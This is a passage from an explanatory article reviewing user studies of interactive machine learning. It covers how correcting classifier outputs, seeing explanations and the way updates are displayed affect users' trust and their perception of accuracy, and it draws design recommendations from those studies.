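| Participants | 107 crowd workers | 144 crowd workers | 94 computing students |
| Effect of feedback type on estimated accuracy | Not significant (p = 0.050) | Not significant (p = 0.39) | Not significant (p = 0.42) |
| Effect of feedback type on trust | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.43) | Not significant (p = 0.23) |
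| Estimated accuracy over the rounds (effect size) | Fell (0.022) | Rose (0.166) | Rose (0.045) |

According to the paper's abstract, correcting boxes lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but the detailed results of the first experiment don't support this. The effect on estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance, with the paper's test statistic giving a p-value nearer 0.057 than 0.050. The only significant effect of correcting boxes was that people thought the system had changed more for the worse (effect size 0.037), and that result barely passed the threshold.

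Two of the four groups in the follow-up's first experiment are the 2020 study's own participants who saw constant accuracy, so the experiment isn't an independent repeat of that study. It is fairer to say that correcting boxes lowered trust in one experiment, and that the follow-up adds weak evidence that it gives users a worse impression.

Telling people that the software was learning had no significant effect. Those who were told this gave an average rating of 4.7 out of 7 to the statement that the system used their feedback correctly, although it had not used any.

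### Does it matter whether feedback is objective?

The researchers attribute the difference between the two tasks to the kind of feedback involved. A face is either in the box or not, so a person who moves the box is fixing an obvious mistake. Choosing the five words that best identify a history passage is partly a matter of opinion, so a person who edits the list may feel they are teaching the model to think as they do.

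The passage experiments count against this explanation. The second group corrected the subject of each passage, which is as objective as the position of a face, yet did not rate the model significantly lower than the group that gave no feedback. With only two subjects to choose from, correcting an answer takes no more work than calling it wrong, so this result fits the idea that extra work makes errors memorable. The third group did extra work on every passage, including those the model got right, whereas people drew boxes around faces only where the system had failed.

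Participants saw reasons for the model's answers with the passages but not with the photographs, a difference the researchers acknowledge. Their estimates of accuracy might have risen because they became familiar with those reasons. Different kinds of feedback can't explain the rise, because estimates also rose among people who gave no feedback. The rise was smaller when the order varied, so the order used in the second experiment may have added to it, although the participants also differed.

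*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the opposite pattern. In this study, crowd workers reviewed 20 emails that a classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball. Some gave no feedback, some corrected or confirmed each label, and some named the three most useful words in each email. Half of each group also saw the three words that had influenced the model most.

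With a weak classifier, naming words lowered perceived accuracy compared with giving no feedback, although choosing words is more subjective than correcting labels. Both kinds of feedback raised trust, so for naming words, trust and perceived accuracy moved in opposite directions. One possible reason is that the researchers had promised to update the model after the last email. Participants may have rated the accuracy of the model they had seen but their trust in the better one they expected.

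Whether feedback is subjective may still affect users' trust, but the experiments don't separate this effect from the effects of having to fix errors, seeing explanations or expecting an update.

### Explanations without a way to respond

The weak classifier had learned from only 16 emails and classified 76.5% of the test emails correctly. Among the 178 participants analyzed in that experiment, seeing the model's reasons increased frustration and reduced trust, while being able to give feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. The worst combination was therefore seeing an explanation without being able to give feedback. However, explanations did not increase frustration significantly more for people who couldn't give feedback than for those who could. Participants mostly blamed the model's poor quality, which the highlighted words had exposed.

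In a second experiment, 180 people used a classifier that labeled 94.4% of test emails correctly. Neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. But people who had to name useful words without seeing which words the model used trusted it less than people who saw no explanations and gave no feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend offering explanations and detailed feedback together, which fits the results of both experiments.

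Many people expected the model to improve even when they had given it no feedback. With the weak classifier, 47% of those who gave no feedback expected better performance on new emails, compared with 59% of those who corrected labels and 76% of those who named words. Of the people who gave no feedback, 53% thought the model would now correctly classify an email it had got wrong. One wrote, "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms".

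After the sessions, the researchers applied the feedback and measured what it was worth.

| | Average expected change (4 = none, 7 = much better) | Measured gain from labels | Measured gain from words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak classifier | 5.2 | 7.1 points | 9.7 points |
| Strong classifier | 5.0 | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |

Participants' expectations were almost the same for both models, although labels improved the weak one about ten times as much, because 20 more labels more than doubled its training data. The gains also show that non-experts can improve a model's performance on unseen emails, since 132 of the 180 people recruited for the first experiment knew little or nothing about machine learning.

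### What to show after an update

Users want to see how their feedback changes the results. In *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation* (Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues, 2020), people chose articles from a news site that adjusted its recommendations when they clicked "like". Of 11 people in the laboratory, nine preferred a version that highlighted what had changed. Eight preferred to preview the effect of a "like" before clicking, partly because they worried about steering the recommendations the wrong way.

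In an online test with 567 people, those whose recommendations updated only after every three likes clicked "like" about eight times on average, while those whose recommendations updated instantly clicked about five times. Laboratory participants said they were clicking to make something happen. A model would learn from those clicks as if they were real preferences. Software that can't retrain immediately should therefore confirm at once that it has saved a correction, and show when the update will come.

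The display should distinguish changes from improvements, because a highlighted change is not evidence that the model has improved. After the chef relabels 12 photographs, it might read: "12 corrections saved. 40 other photographs now have a different answer. Accuracy not yet checked." After a larger batch of corrections, the software could check accuracy on a development set and show the margin of error. Updating the score after every click would encourage the kind of overfitting that occurred with the film reviews.

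### Corrections that do nothing or do harm

One of the three update methods in the topic-model study often failed to carry out requests. On a scale where 1 means the model did exactly what the user asked, this method scored 0.06 for changing the order of words, while the other two scored 0.53 and 0.67. Participants noticed the failures, and those who used this method made fewer changes and stopped sooner, perhaps because they felt ignored.

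A correction can have no visible effect for several reasons, and the user needs to know which one applies. If the update is still running, the user should wait. If one photograph was too little evidence, the user should label more like it. If the correction conflicts with earlier labels, the software could show the conflicting examples, such as three tins of tuna that the user had accepted.

*Why Didn't You Listen to Me?* (2019) asks how a system should signal that a user's wishes conflict with reality, and suggests that giving users control may be undesirable in such cases. Whether it is undesirable depends on who decides what is right. When a chef searches personal photographs, the chef's preference should win. In a hospital, the software could hold back a nurse's correction if it lowers accuracy on the development set, and list the patients whose predictions became wrong. A colleague could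 then review the correction and the listed cases, since the recorded outcomes may also contain mistakes.

Undo is useful mainly after large changes. In the topic-model study, people used it 58 times in roughly 3,000 changes, most often after deleting or splitting a topic. A tool that lets users label hundreds of items at once should offer a preview first and an undo button afterwards. It should also make clear what undo does, because restoring an earlier version of the model discards every later correction, while removing one correction and retraining keeps the others but takes as long as any other update.

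Almost everyone in that study believed they had improved the model, and users can't undo harm they don't notice. Software should therefore save earlier versions of the model and offer to restore one when measured accuracy clearly falls.

### When not to ask for feedback

Software shouldn't ask for feedback that nobody will use. People may still expect the model to learn, so the display should state plainly that it doesn't.

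Developers should also hesitate to make the people who rely on a model correct its obvious errors all day. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a case in which train operators switched off alarms they distrusted, and accidents then increased significantly. A hospital could have other staff label routine cases and let the nurses who rely on the model report errors when they choose. This may affect trust less, but the experiments required everyone to respond to every item, so they don't show how people react to optional feedback.

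When nurses have to label cases that the model is unsure about, the software should show them how it chose those cases, because the model will probably make more mistakes on these cases than it does overall. Also showing the model's accuracy on a random sample would help nurses judge more fairly how far to trust it.
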